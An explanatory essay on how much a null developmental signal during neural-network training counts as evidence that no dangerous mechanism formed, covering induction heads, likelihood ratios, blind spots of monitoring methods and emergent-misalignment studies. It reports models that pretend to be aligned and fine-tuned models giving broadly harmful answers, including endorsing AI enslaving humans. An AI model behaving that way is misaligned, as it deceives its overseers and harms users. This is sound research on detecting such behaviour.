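# The evidential weight of null developmental signals in AI safety arguments

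## What a null developmental signal is, and the argument built on it

A developmental signal is a quantity that researchers measure repeatedly while a neural network trains, because a sudden change in it often marks when a new internal mechanism forms. A null developmental signal, or null signal, is one in which researchers detected no relevant change. People in AI safety are interested in null signals because the lack of change may suggest that nothing dangerous formed in the network. How strongly a null signal supports that conclusion depends mostly on whether the method would have detected a dangerous mechanism if one had formed.

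### Training, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns probabilities to the next token. Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds the network some text, compares its predictions with the tokens that followed, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, called "stochastic" because each step uses a small random batch of the data.

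The prediction error is called the loss. The per-token loss is the error on one token in one context, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Engineers mostly watch the average of these losses over many tokens. The loss curve plots this average against training time, and it typically falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. During training, engineers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has the checkpoints can load and measure them, so researchers can reconstruct much of a network's history after training has ended, though they can only infer what happened between checkpoints.

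Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the resulting internal computations. A mechanism is a part of those computations that produces a particular kind of behaviour. The induction head is the best-studied mechanism that forms at a visible moment.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models, and their layers contain attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which marks each position in the text with the token just before it. When the current token is A, the induction head can then find an earlier position marked with A, read the token there, B, and raise the probability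 that B comes next. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, a model with induction heads predicts the last token of a repeated "The Dursleys" much better than it did before those heads formed. It predicts "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" less well, because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

These heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Olsson and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, which shows how much a model gains from more context. The gain rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of information) before this window to about 0.4 nats after it, and stayed there for the rest of training. On the ordinary loss curve, the change appeared as a small bump, the only place where the curve steepened instead of continuing to flatten.

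The evidence that the bump came from induction heads forming is strongest in small models. One-layer networks, which have no earlier layer to hold the partner head, showed no bump and hardly any gain from context. When the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could do both jobs, one-layer networks acquired the ability to use context. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only networks eliminated almost all of the gain. For large models the evidence is weaker and rests mainly on timing. The team had 200 checkpoints for each small model but about 15 for each large one, spaced so that the number of training steps doubled from one to the next, which would put only about one of them inside the window. A later study, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), found the same coincidence in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. The network first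 picked at random between the two labels in its context. Then its loss fell suddenly to nearly zero, its accuracy reached 99.99%, and induction heads emerged at the same point.

### Two further signals

Loss is the oldest developmental signal. Researchers have since added others, such as the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures a network's effective complexity from the shape of the loss surface around its current weights. If many small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, the LLC is low and the network is simple in this sense.

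A susceptibility measures how much a property of a network component, such as an attention head, responds to a small shift in the data distribution, say slightly more code and slightly less encyclopaedia text. Researchers can compute it for many components and text samples to see which components matter for which kinds of data.

Both signals are task-agnostic, meaning researchers can compute them without naming a behaviour or mechanism in advance. This makes them attractive to anyone worried about a mechanism that nobody has thought to test for.

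### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Much of the literature calls an event like the induction-head bump a phase change or phase transition. These terms have at least three meanings, some stronger than others.

Used loosely, "phase transition" means a visible sudden change in a curve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models. They apply it to qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal representations, without assuming that the two shift together or that either shift is discontinuous.

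A more exact meaning comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning that Sumio Watanabe founded. The theory replaces the single training run with an idealised learner that keeps a probability distribution, the Bayesian posterior, over all possible settings of the weights and updates it as data arrive. With few examples, most of the probability sits in a region of weight space where solutions are simple, even if not very accurate. As examples accumulate, accuracy counts for more, and a Bayesian phase transition occurs when, at some critical number of examples, most of the probability jumps to another region.

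Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked this out for a tiny network that compresses its inputs into two hidden dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. With six inputs, the weights can form a regular pentagon, with a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7, or a hexagon, with a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. The theory favours the pentagon, which has the lower LLC, when data are scarce, and the hexagon, which has the lower loss, when data are plentiful. In ordinary training of such networks, the loss also fell in steps, each accompanied by a jump in the estimated LLC. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed that sudden changes in training curves have a Bayesian phase transition "standing behind them". This hypothesis leaves open that some sudden changes have another cause.

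Physicists use the term most strictly, for an abrupt change in the bulk properties of a system with very many parts as a condition such as temperature passes a critical value. The jump of the posterior can meet this definition, and Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes it as a first-order phase transition, like the melting of ice. A sudden change in a single training run is not a phase transition in this sense, because the run traces one path through weight space, much like a single particle, and physics doesn't define phase transitions for single particles.

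This difference has already caused disputes. Timaeus, a research organisation, launched in October 2023 to study transitions in training. A commenter on its launch announcement granted that induction heads probably give an S-shaped loss curve in some cases, but doubted that the shape had anything to do with the minima of some energy, as the physical definition requires. A co-author of Chen and colleagues' paper replied that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions outside toy networks, though there was reason to be fairly confident that they exist. "Transition" is therefore the safer word for a change concentrated in a short stretch of training. "Phase transition" is better kept for the Bayesian and physical senses, which imply a claim about what causes the curve's shape.

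### Where the hope came from

The programme that tied transitions to safety began in mid-2023, after a first summit of singular learning theorists and AI alignment researchers. Biologists explain an adult organism partly through the key steps in its growth from an embryo, and the programme's founding document, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed to explain a trained network in the same way, one transition at a time. Its working hypothesis was that some knowledge and computation would form gradually, but enough would emerge through phase transitions to make them "a valid organizing principle". The agenda made testing that hypothesis an immediate priority and listed ways it could fail, the first being that large structures such as induction heads form in transitions while almost everything else arrives gradually.

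The safety motive was to catch dangerous structure as it formed. At a minimum, researchers would detect that something had changed inside the network, trace the change to a subset of the weights, and tell evaluators when and where to look. Ideally, they would intervene before misaligned values or a capability for deception developed, or abort the training run. Behavioural tests alone seemed insufficient. Hoogland gives the example of two models, one aligned and the other only pretending to be, that behave identically in training but differently after deployment. Barez and colleagues add that if a capability can appear after a little more training, testing the behaviour of an intermediate checkpoint gives limited assurance about the final model.

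Timaeus set out to learn whether many important structures form in transitions, and warned at its launch that naive probes might miss transitions that exist. In 2026 its researchers joined alignment researchers from the UK AI Security Institute in a new nonprofit, Resolution, where singular learning theory is one of several research bets.

The 2023 agenda covers what researchers could do when they detect a transition, but not what they may conclude when they detect none.

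### Three kinds of null

"We saw nothing" can describe three quite different results.

A null developmental signal can mean that researchers detected no change at all. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer networks are a harmless example, because their loss fell smoothly. Such a result would be surprising over the whole training of a large model, which has so much to learn. It would be less surprising during a short stretch of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on narrower data.

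A null signal can also mean that no change was left unexplained. The signal moved, perhaps many times, but researchers traced every movement to a mechanism they understand and consider harmless. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the LLC to divide the training of a language model with about 3 million weights into five stages. In the first, the model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, it learned common longer sequences and began to use the position of tokens. In the third and fourth, it formed the two parts of the induction mechanism. They found no significant change in structure or behaviour in the fifth stage, so they could not have reported this kind of null for that run.

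In the remaining kind of null, no change matched a known dangerous signature. To establish this, researchers need a catalogue of the traces that dangerous mechanisms leave, which they can compare with each change. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which could supply part of this catalogue. These are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice, and personality changes during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along them. A run that moved along none of these directions would give this kind of null, whatever else had changed in the network.

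A run with no change automatically passes the other two tests, but a run in which nothing matched a dangerous signature may still contain many changes that nobody understands.

### The argument in five premises

A dangerous mechanism is one that would cause serious harm in some situation the model may meet, whether or not it has acted yet. The inference from a null signal to the absence of such a mechanism needs five premises:

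1. A dangerous mechanism would form in a transition.
2. The transition would move the measured quantity by more than noise.
3. The measurement covered the data, the network components and the training times where the movement would appear.
4. Researchers would have recognised the movement as a sign of danger.
5. Researchers saw nothing of the kind.

Therefore, no dangerous mechanism formed.

Premises 1 to 4 together imply that if a dangerous mechanism had formed, a researcher would have noticed it. By premise 5, no researcher did, so no such mechanism formed. Only premise 5 reports an observation. The others concern what would have happened if the mechanism had formed, and a run that yielded a null cannot establish that by itself. They need support from theory, or from other runs in which researchers know that a mechanism of the relevant kind formed.

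Induction heads illustrate each step of this reasoning. Suppose a researcher trains a small language model, finds no bump in the loss and concludes that no induction heads formed. Evidence from dozens of earlier models indicates that these heads form in a transition that affects even the average loss. Ordinary text contains plenty of repetition, and with 200 checkpoints the researcher is unlikely to miss the transition. The researcher also knows what to look for, because a simple test on repeated random tokens distinguishes induction heads from other heads.

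What premise 4 must establish depends on which kind of null premise 5 reports. If the signal never moved, there was nothing to recognise, and the argument rests on the first three premises. If it moved and researchers explained every movement, premise 4 requires that their explanations were correct and that no dangerous mechanism formed unnoticed alongside a harmless one. If they only checked for known signatures, premise 4 requires that their catalogue already contained the dangerous mechanism's signature, even if no researcher has yet seen that mechanism in any network.

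## When the absence of a signal counts as evidence

The five-premise argument is an argument from ignorance, which concludes that something doesn't exist because nobody has found evidence that it does. Logic textbooks have long treated such arguments as fallacies, a tradition that goes back to John Locke. Scientists have a similar warning, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it in 2002 when commenting on United Nations inspectors' failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. People who repeat this slogan often have a good reason, but it has exceptions, so a null signal can sometimes count against a dangerous mechanism.

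### Why the slogan is false as a general rule

Suppose someone in a cabin wonders whether a bear came by in the night. Tracks in the snow would be evidence of a bear, because tracks are more likely if a bear came than if none did. A lack of tracks must then be less likely if a bear came than if none did, since the probabilities of tracks and no tracks add up to 100% in each case. Finding no tracks is therefore evidence that no bear came. In symbols, H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true:

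P(E | H) > P(E | not H) if and only if P(not E | H) < P(not E | not H)

Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses the term "risk principle" for the idea that one result of a test can support a hypothesis only if another possible result would count against it.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the bear example to show what the inference depends on. The person in the cabin must not already be certain that a bear came, and they must look outside, because otherwise they would see no tracks either way. They must also take into account everything else they know. If a friend staying in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, the snow would be clean whether or not a bear came, so clean snow would not be evidence that no bear came.

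If engineers had adjusted the training settings until the loss curve came out smooth, they would probably have got a smooth curve whatever formed inside the network, so the curve would be weak evidence at best of what happened there.

Eva and Hartmann point out that standard Bayesian theory, in which people update their probabilities as evidence arrives, has no agreed rule for updating on the absence of relevant evidence. One of their examples is a person who believes a defendant innocent because nobody can prove guilt. This is less of a problem for null signals, because a null signal is the result of a measurement. Researchers can ask how probable that result was if a mechanism formed and how probable it was if none did.

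As Stephens acknowledges, the risk principle gives the direction of the evidence but not its strength. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose work Strevens was discussing, concluded that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is best understood to mean that, in many interesting cases, absence of evidence is only very weak evidence of absence.

### When a null is worth almost nothing

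Medicine has good examples of null results that are very weak evidence. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result even if the treatments really differed by the amount they were looking for. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

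Such mistakes can be harmful. Altman and Bland also discuss 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given to patients after a heart attack. Only five trials found a statistically significant benefit, but the 24 trials combined showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Most of the trials had been too small, and doctors were slow to recognize the benefit of streptokinase.

Yet people rely on negative evidence all the time, and often they are right to. Most of us would accept that a drug is safe if many proper tests had found no side effects, but not that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, argue that the first argument is stronger because of the probabilities involved. A proper toxicity test would probably reveal a toxic drug, whereas we have no test that we'd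 expect to detect a ghost, and most people think ghosts improbable to begin with.

Oaksford and Hahn (2004) introduced this account in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, arguing that the textbook examples are weak but not unsound. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) extended it to circular and slippery-slope arguments, whose strength also depends on their content. There is some evidence that people already reason roughly this way. When Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate short dialogues from 0 to 10, arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and arguments from unreliable ones 3.21. Negative arguments averaged slightly lower than positive ones (4.27 against 4.53). These ratings are evidence of how people reason, but the case for reasoning this way rests on probability theory.

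### The likelihood ratio of a null

Two error rates determine how much evidence a null signal provides. The miss rate, m, is the probability that the method reports nothing when a dangerous mechanism has formed. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it reports a relevant change when no such mechanism has formed.

If a dangerous mechanism formed, the probability of a null is m. If none formed, the probability of a null is 1 − f, because the only alternative is a false alarm. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio (LR) of the null:

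LR = m / (1 − f)

A ratio below 1 means that the null counts against the mechanism, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that it is no evidence either way. To use the ratio, a researcher turns the probability they held before seeing the result, called the prior, into odds. They then multiply:

odds after the null = LR × odds before the null

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a dangerous mechanism formed, and f is 0.2. The odds are 1 to 9, or about 0.111. If the method misses half of all dangerous mechanisms, so that m is 0.5, the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The odds fall to about 0.069, a probability of about 6.5%. If the method misses only one in twenty, so that m is 0.05, the ratio is 0.0625 and the probability falls to about 0.7%. These numbers, like the others below, are illustrative.

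The trial with 100 patients had a miss rate of 95%. The usual threshold for statistical significance allows a false alarm 5% of the time, so a null result was also 95% likely if the treatments were equally good. The same formula therefore gives a ratio of 0.95/0.95 = 1, and a reader who knew this should not have changed their mind at all.

A low miss rate isn't enough. A method that raises the alarm in 95% of training runs, whatever formed in them, misses only 5% of dangerous mechanisms. But its false-alarm rate is also 95%, so the ratio is again 1, and a null from it is no evidence that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

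Hahn and colleagues reach equivalent formulas from a test's sensitivity, which is 1 − m, and its selectivity, which is 1 − f. They also show that, for someone who starts at 50% and uses a test that does better than chance, a positive result is more trustworthy than a negative one when selectivity is higher than sensitivity. This is often the case in clinical and psychological tests. The method with m = 0.05 and f = 0.2 has a higher sensitivity (0.95) than selectivity (0.8). Its null would take the cautious researcher from 10% to 0.7%, while an alarm would take them only to about 35%. If developmental methods turn out to have many false alarms and few misses, researchers may learn more from null results than from alarms.

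### Mechanisms that the method cannot register

The analysis so far has used a single miss rate, which assumes that every dangerous mechanism is equally likely to go undetected. The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how this assumption can go wrong.

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. Its flight recorders carried beacons designed to emit sound on contact with water. Two ships listened for them for 31 days, until the batteries should have run out, and heard nothing. Sonar searches of other areas in August 2009 and in the spring of 2010 also failed. The French accident investigators then commissioned a new probability map of the seabed, described in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014). Searchers used the map in 2011 and found the wreck after one week.

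Stone and colleagues represented the possible locations of the wreck with 75,000 points. After each failed search, they multiplied the probability of each point by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. This shifted probability from places the searchers had covered well to places they had covered badly, without treating any searched area as empty.

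Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, notes that the acoustic search seems to have covered the crash site, but the beacons had failed. If the later searchers had ruled out that area, they would not have found the aircraft. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) adds that the search ships would very likely have detected working beacons, and that a correct update has to allow for both beacons that worked but escaped detection and beacons that never worked. The search could not have detected silent beacons, however unlikely it was to miss working ones.

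A method for monitoring training can have the same weakness. Let b, the blind share, be the probability that a dangerous mechanism, if one formed, is of a kind that the method cannot register at all. It might act only on data that nobody measured, for example. For such a mechanism, the method behaves as if nothing had formed, so it gives a null with probability 1 − f. The remaining share, 1 − b, consists of mechanisms that the method can register, and it misses these at rate m. Together:

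P(null | a dangerous mechanism formed) = b(1 − f) + (1 − b)m

Dividing by 1 − f, the probability of a null if no dangerous mechanism formed, gives:

LR = b + (1 − b) × m / (1 − f)

The last term cannot be negative, so the ratio cannot fall below b. If b is 0.3, m is 0.05 and f is 0.2, the ratio is about 0.34, and the 10% prior falls only to about 3.7%. Without a blind share, the same method would lower it to 0.7%. With b at 0.3, even a method that never missed anything within its reach would lower it only to 3.2%.

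Once the miss rate of such a method is fairly low, most of the remaining gains come from extending it to mechanisms it could not detect before. Halving the miss rate, from 0.05 to 0.025, would lower the 3.7% only to about 3.5%, while halving the blind share, from 0.3 to 0.15, would lower it to about 2.2%.

### Why repeated nulls add little

Likelihood ratios from several nulls can be multiplied only if the nulls are independent pieces of evidence. They are not independent if the methods are blind to the same mechanisms, because a mechanism that escaped the first measurement for that reason will escape the others as well. In that case, multiplying ten ratios of 0.34 would wrongly reduce the 10% prior to about 1 in 390,000.

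For k nulls with the same blind share, and otherwise independent errors, the correct ratio is:

LR = b + (1 − b) × (m / (1 − f))^k

With the same numbers as before, a second null lowers the probability from 3.7% to about 3.3%. Eight more lower it to 3.2%, where it stays. Later nulls add little because the first one raised the blind share from 30% to about 87% of the probability of a dangerous mechanism. Any further search that leaves out this share mostly covers places that researchers have already checked.

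A second method with unrelated blind spots would be much more useful. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first method's, two nulls would bring the probability down to about 1.3%. Researchers can easily misjudge whether two methods' errors are independent. The local learning coefficient and susceptibilities are different quantities, but researchers compute both on data they have chosen, so both could miss a mechanism that responds only to a phrase missing from that data.

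Unanimous results can even be a bad sign. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups in which each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They added a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect, guilty or not, 90% of the time. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%, and beyond a certain point each extra witness lowers it. Ten witnesses this unreliable would all pick out a guilty suspect in a fair line-up only about once in 700 times, so when all ten agree, bias becomes a serious explanation.

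The equivalent for null signals is a fault in the measurement. If a method has a false-alarm rate of 0.2 and a team uses it on twenty harmless training runs, it should raise at least one false alarm about 99% of the time. Twenty nulls in a row would be a reason to check whether the code works. Gunn and colleagues' line-up model makes the simplifying assumption that bias affects either every witness or none, but a software fault could easily affect every measurement in a series.

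### One named mechanism, or anything dangerous

The blind share also explains why a null can be strong evidence against one mechanism but weak evidence against danger in general. The claim that a dangerous mechanism formed covers many possibilities, and its likelihood ratio is the average of their ratios, weighted by their prior probabilities. If most of the prior probability lies on possibilities that the signal covers poorly, the few it covers well cannot lower the average much.

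Suppose a researcher assigns 1% to one particular mechanism and 9% to all other dangerous mechanisms. The method can detect only the named mechanism, with m = 0.05 and f = 0.2. A null reduces the probability of the named mechanism from 1% to about 0.06%, but the probability that something dangerous formed falls only from 10% to about 9.1%. A report that gave only the first reduction would be accurate but could still mislead a reader worried about danger in general.

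Hahn and colleagues discuss this difference in terms of "epistemic closure", meaning how complete a source of information is. Railway timetables list every stop, so if Hatfield isn't listed for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle, the train doesn't stop there. Closure can also be partial. Suppose the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he is not coming. This is strong evidence that Smith is coming if everyone has replied, but weak evidence if nobody has replied yet.

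The absence of a developmental signal is fairly good evidence that induction heads have not formed, at least in small models, because researchers know what change to expect and have seen it many times. It is weaker evidence that a model has not developed "anything dangerous", because nobody knows how many different developments that phrase covers.

### What if nobody knows the numbers?

All of this assumes values for m, b and the prior. The main objection to treating null signals as evidence is that it is hard to say where these values would come from for a mechanism nobody has ever seen in a network.

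Strevens illustrates the general version of the objection with fossils. Suppose an expedition searches for fossils of a species that may have existed between two known ones, and finds none. If the species never existed, finding nothing was practically certain. If it did exist, the probability of finding nothing depends on where it lived, how often its remains fossilized, and whether any of those fossils ended up where the expedition was digging. Scientists can reasonably disagree about all of these. They will agree that the failed search is some evidence against the species having existed, but they have no shared basis for saying how much, so they cannot tell whether the species never existed or nobody has looked hard enough. A successful search avoids this problem because a single fossil settles that the species existed.

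Strevens concludes that a failed search provides only subjective evidence. He offers this as an interpretation of the statisticians' slogan, but thinks it may go a little too far. It does seem too strong as a general rule, since scientists often have to act on probabilities that are partly judgement. Stone and colleagues used subjective weights to make the map that led searchers to the wreck. But they had records of earlier crashes and a reasonable idea of what sonar can detect, whereas a researcher who wants to rule out an unknown kind of mechanism may have nothing comparable.

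Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that scientists who study the distant past commonly appeal to the absence of evidence, even though they are rarely likely to find any. Brewer considers this justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. This defence is sensible, and a null signal from a model could be useful in the same way if it led researchers to ask what their method would have missed. That would give them a reason to investigate further, but not a reason to believe that the model is safe.

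If the exact values are unknown, one can work with bounds. For any method that does better than chance, the likelihood ratio rises when b, m or f rises, so upper limits on all three give an upper limit on the ratio. If b is at most 0.4, m at most 0.1 and f at most 0.2, the ratio is at most 0.475, and a 10% prior falls to about 5% or less. Critics can use a lower limit on b. If b is at least 0.2, no null from this method will bring a 10% prior below about 2.2%, whatever the miss rate.

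Medical researchers also tend to report which effects a null result doesn't rule out. In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) criticise a study for concluding that removing children's adenoids doesn't prevent ear infections, when its results were compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

Another approach is to try a range of values and see how much the answer changes. The table shows the probability that remains after a null result, with m fixed at 0.05 and f at 0.2.

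| Prior | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 6.3% | 12.8% | 21.1% |

The results run from 0.2% to 21%, so a null cannot settle a disagreement between people whose priors differ this much, but the table shows where they disagree. It also shows that a large blind share greatly weakens a null. With b at 0.6, a null from a method that catches 95% of what it can register has the same evidential weight as one from a method that has no blind share but misses half of everything. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior, so a team can report a range for the ratio and let readers apply their own priors. How low the final probability must be depends on the harm at stake. Altman and Bland made a similar point about public health in 1995, when they questioned whether a lack of evidence is a good enough reason to do nothing.

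Bounds and ranges both need some basis, and the blind share, b, is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Researchers can estimate m by planting known mechanisms in test models and counting how many the method misses. They can estimate f by applying the method to runs they have good reason to think harmless. But they cannot plant a kind of mechanism that nobody has thought of, so any upper limit on b for "anything dangerous" is partly a judgement about how much remains undiscovered.

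The more reliable option is to claim less. Strevens allows an exception when the search has covered every place the thing could be, and a narrow enough claim can come close to this. A team might claim only that fine-tuning did not create a mechanism that makes the model write insecure code whenever a certain type of phrase appears. It can build test models that contain such mechanisms, vary the phrases and training settings, and measure how often the method fails. Its estimate of m would still depend on the test models resembling the real one, and dangerous mechanisms outside the defined class would remain about as probable as they were before the null result.

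## Whether dangerous mechanisms form in sudden steps

Premise 1 of the argument is that a dangerous mechanism would form in a transition, a change concentrated in a short stretch of training. If some dangerous mechanisms form gradually instead, they add to the share that a method looking only for sudden changes cannot detect. The evidence for stepwise formation is fairly strong in research on ordinary language learning, but much weaker in research on models that become harmful.

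### Steps in the loss on single tokens

The best evidence for stepwise learning comes from pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, instead of the average across tokens. They studied more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion weights and up to 300 billion tokens of training text. The loss on a typical token stayed near a high level, fell over a fairly short stretch of training, and then stayed near a lower one.

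They summarised each fall with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. For token i at training time t:

loss_i(t) ≈ low_i + Δ_i × [1 − σ(λ_i(t − τ_i))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here low_i is the loss after the fall. The learning time, τ, is when the loss is halfway down, and the size, Δ, is the total fall. The sharpness, λ, sets how quickly the loss falls. It takes about 4.4/λ units of training time to go from 10% to 90% of the way down.

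Plotting the speed of the fall instead of the loss gives a pulse for each token, centred on its learning time, with height Δλ/4 and area Δ. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time, aligned the pulses at their centres, and found that early and late pulses had nearly the same shape. Average pulses were also nearly identical across seven kinds of text. For each kind, the median size of the fall was within 5% of the median for all tokens, and the median sharpness was within about 16%.

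The timing differed between kinds of token. The model learned tokens in books and general web pages early and tokens in code late, frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that needed a long context.

To test whether timing alone could explain the smooth loss curve, the team gave every token the same average pulse, g, and kept only the distribution of learning times, p(τ). The speed at which the average loss falls should then be:

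speed(t) ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ

The reconstruction closely matched the measured speed. Many tokens are learned early and progressively fewer are learned later, roughly following a power law, so the total falls smoothly although its parts fall in steps. In four more runs of a very small model, with different data mixtures and ways of splitting text into tokens, the reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in speed.

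Wang and colleagues provide some causal evidence from an experiment on artificial arithmetic problems. When they increased the share of problems in a chosen group by up to 10 percentage points, the model learned more examples earlier, but the height of the pulses hardly changed. A pattern's frequency in the data therefore seems to affect when its step occurs more than how steep the step is. If the same were true of dangerous mechanisms, one that depended on rare training examples would form late but still abruptly, as premise 1 requires.

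### How far this evidence reaches

Less of this evidence concerns training time than the figure of 110 runs suggests. Fifty of the runs varied the amount of data and 60 varied the size of the model, so a "step" in those sweeps is a difference between separately trained models rather than a change during one model's training. The evidence on training time comes mainly from one model with 1.5 billion weights and from two extra runs with different random starts, in which the same tokens fell at similar times. Earlier runs can therefore give researchers some idea of when to expect a step, which matters for null signals.

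Wang and colleagues chose the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the main fall from noisy data, and don't claim that learning follows this exact curve. A sigmoid with a low λ fits a slow decline quite well, so a good fit is not by itself evidence of abruptness. The curve can also represent only one fall per token, so it would merge two smaller falls or miss one.

The most important limit is that the loss on a token can fall suddenly without a mechanism having formed suddenly. To explain the learning times, Wang and colleagues suggest that a token becomes easy to predict only once the model has learned the last of the regularities that the prediction depends on. On this account, the model may have learned the other regularities much earlier, at any speed. The loss could also fall because the model began to apply an old mechanism in a new context. And one mechanism can cause many falls, as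 induction heads do when they improve predictions wherever text repeats.

### When fine-tuned models become harmful

More direct evidence on premise 1 comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. On selected questions unrelated to code, the original model gave no misaligned answers, while 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including some that recommended that AI enslave humans.

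The best-known report of an abrupt change is *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned a model by freezing its weights and training only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition that can push the network's internal activity along just one direction. *An Emergent Mirage*, by Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), describes the result as a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes and reports an attempt to reproduce it.

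Both teams looked for moments when the adapter's vector changed direction. At each training step, they subtracted the current vector from the vectors five steps earlier and five steps later, then computed the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The cosine is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has turned back on itself, so a sudden rise indicates a sharp turn.

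Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The measure spiked at around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't line up with the misalignment rate and did not recur in the later phases. The measure rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The misalignment rate jumped soon after training on risky advice began.

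This failure to reproduce the transition isn't decisive, because it concerns a single model and Rao and colleagues appear to have compared a spike from their rank-1 run with misalignment rates from a run with a larger adapter. Still, it is evidence that a turn in the weights and a change in behaviour can each occur without the other. A monitor based on this measure would therefore raise false alarms and miss some changes in behaviour.

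In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned each model on secure code. Each run lasted about 40 steps. Only two models became misaligned with both random seeds, and three more with one seed. In these seven runs, the models had acquired an average of 93% of the coding skill by the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment. In one run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment held steady until step 8 and then fell sharply.

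By contrast, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average at about 39% progress. Early stopping could not separate the misalignment from the task because the two were too closely linked. The same kind of harmful trait can therefore emerge late and fairly abruptly, or early and alongside an ordinary skill, depending on the training data.

These onset times depend partly on sample size. Schreiber and Goldstein treated a checkpoint as safe if the model trained on insecure code did not score significantly worse than its counterpart, with 720 sampled answers per model. A slow decline would cross the significance threshold only after some time, and a larger sample would have shown an earlier onset. They also had a checkpoint only about every five steps, so they could not tell a change that took one step from a change that took four.

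They also cite a 2025 analysis by Arnold and Lörch, which divided the behavioural change during such fine-tuning into parts. Changes in alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift and came last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. In a run like this, a measure of overall behavioural change would show a transition, but it would mostly reflect harmless changes and would peak before alignment degraded.

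### Evidence of gradual onset

Betley and colleagues found a more gradual change when they tracked an open model with 32 billion weights. They tested checkpoints every 10 steps, with five random seeds, and measured the probability the model assigned to harmful answers. In one format, the model completed a reply to someone who has had enough of their husband, and the next word could be "therapist" or "hitman".

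Models trained on secure code and models trained on insecure code both changed quickly at first. After about 40 steps, the log-probability of harmful answers kept rising steadily in the insecure models but levelled off or fell in the secure ones. In their supplement, Betley and colleagues nevertheless class emergent misalignment as "a distinct category of phase-transition". They can only be using the term loosely, since a steady rise over much of a run is not a transition in the sense that premise 1 needs.

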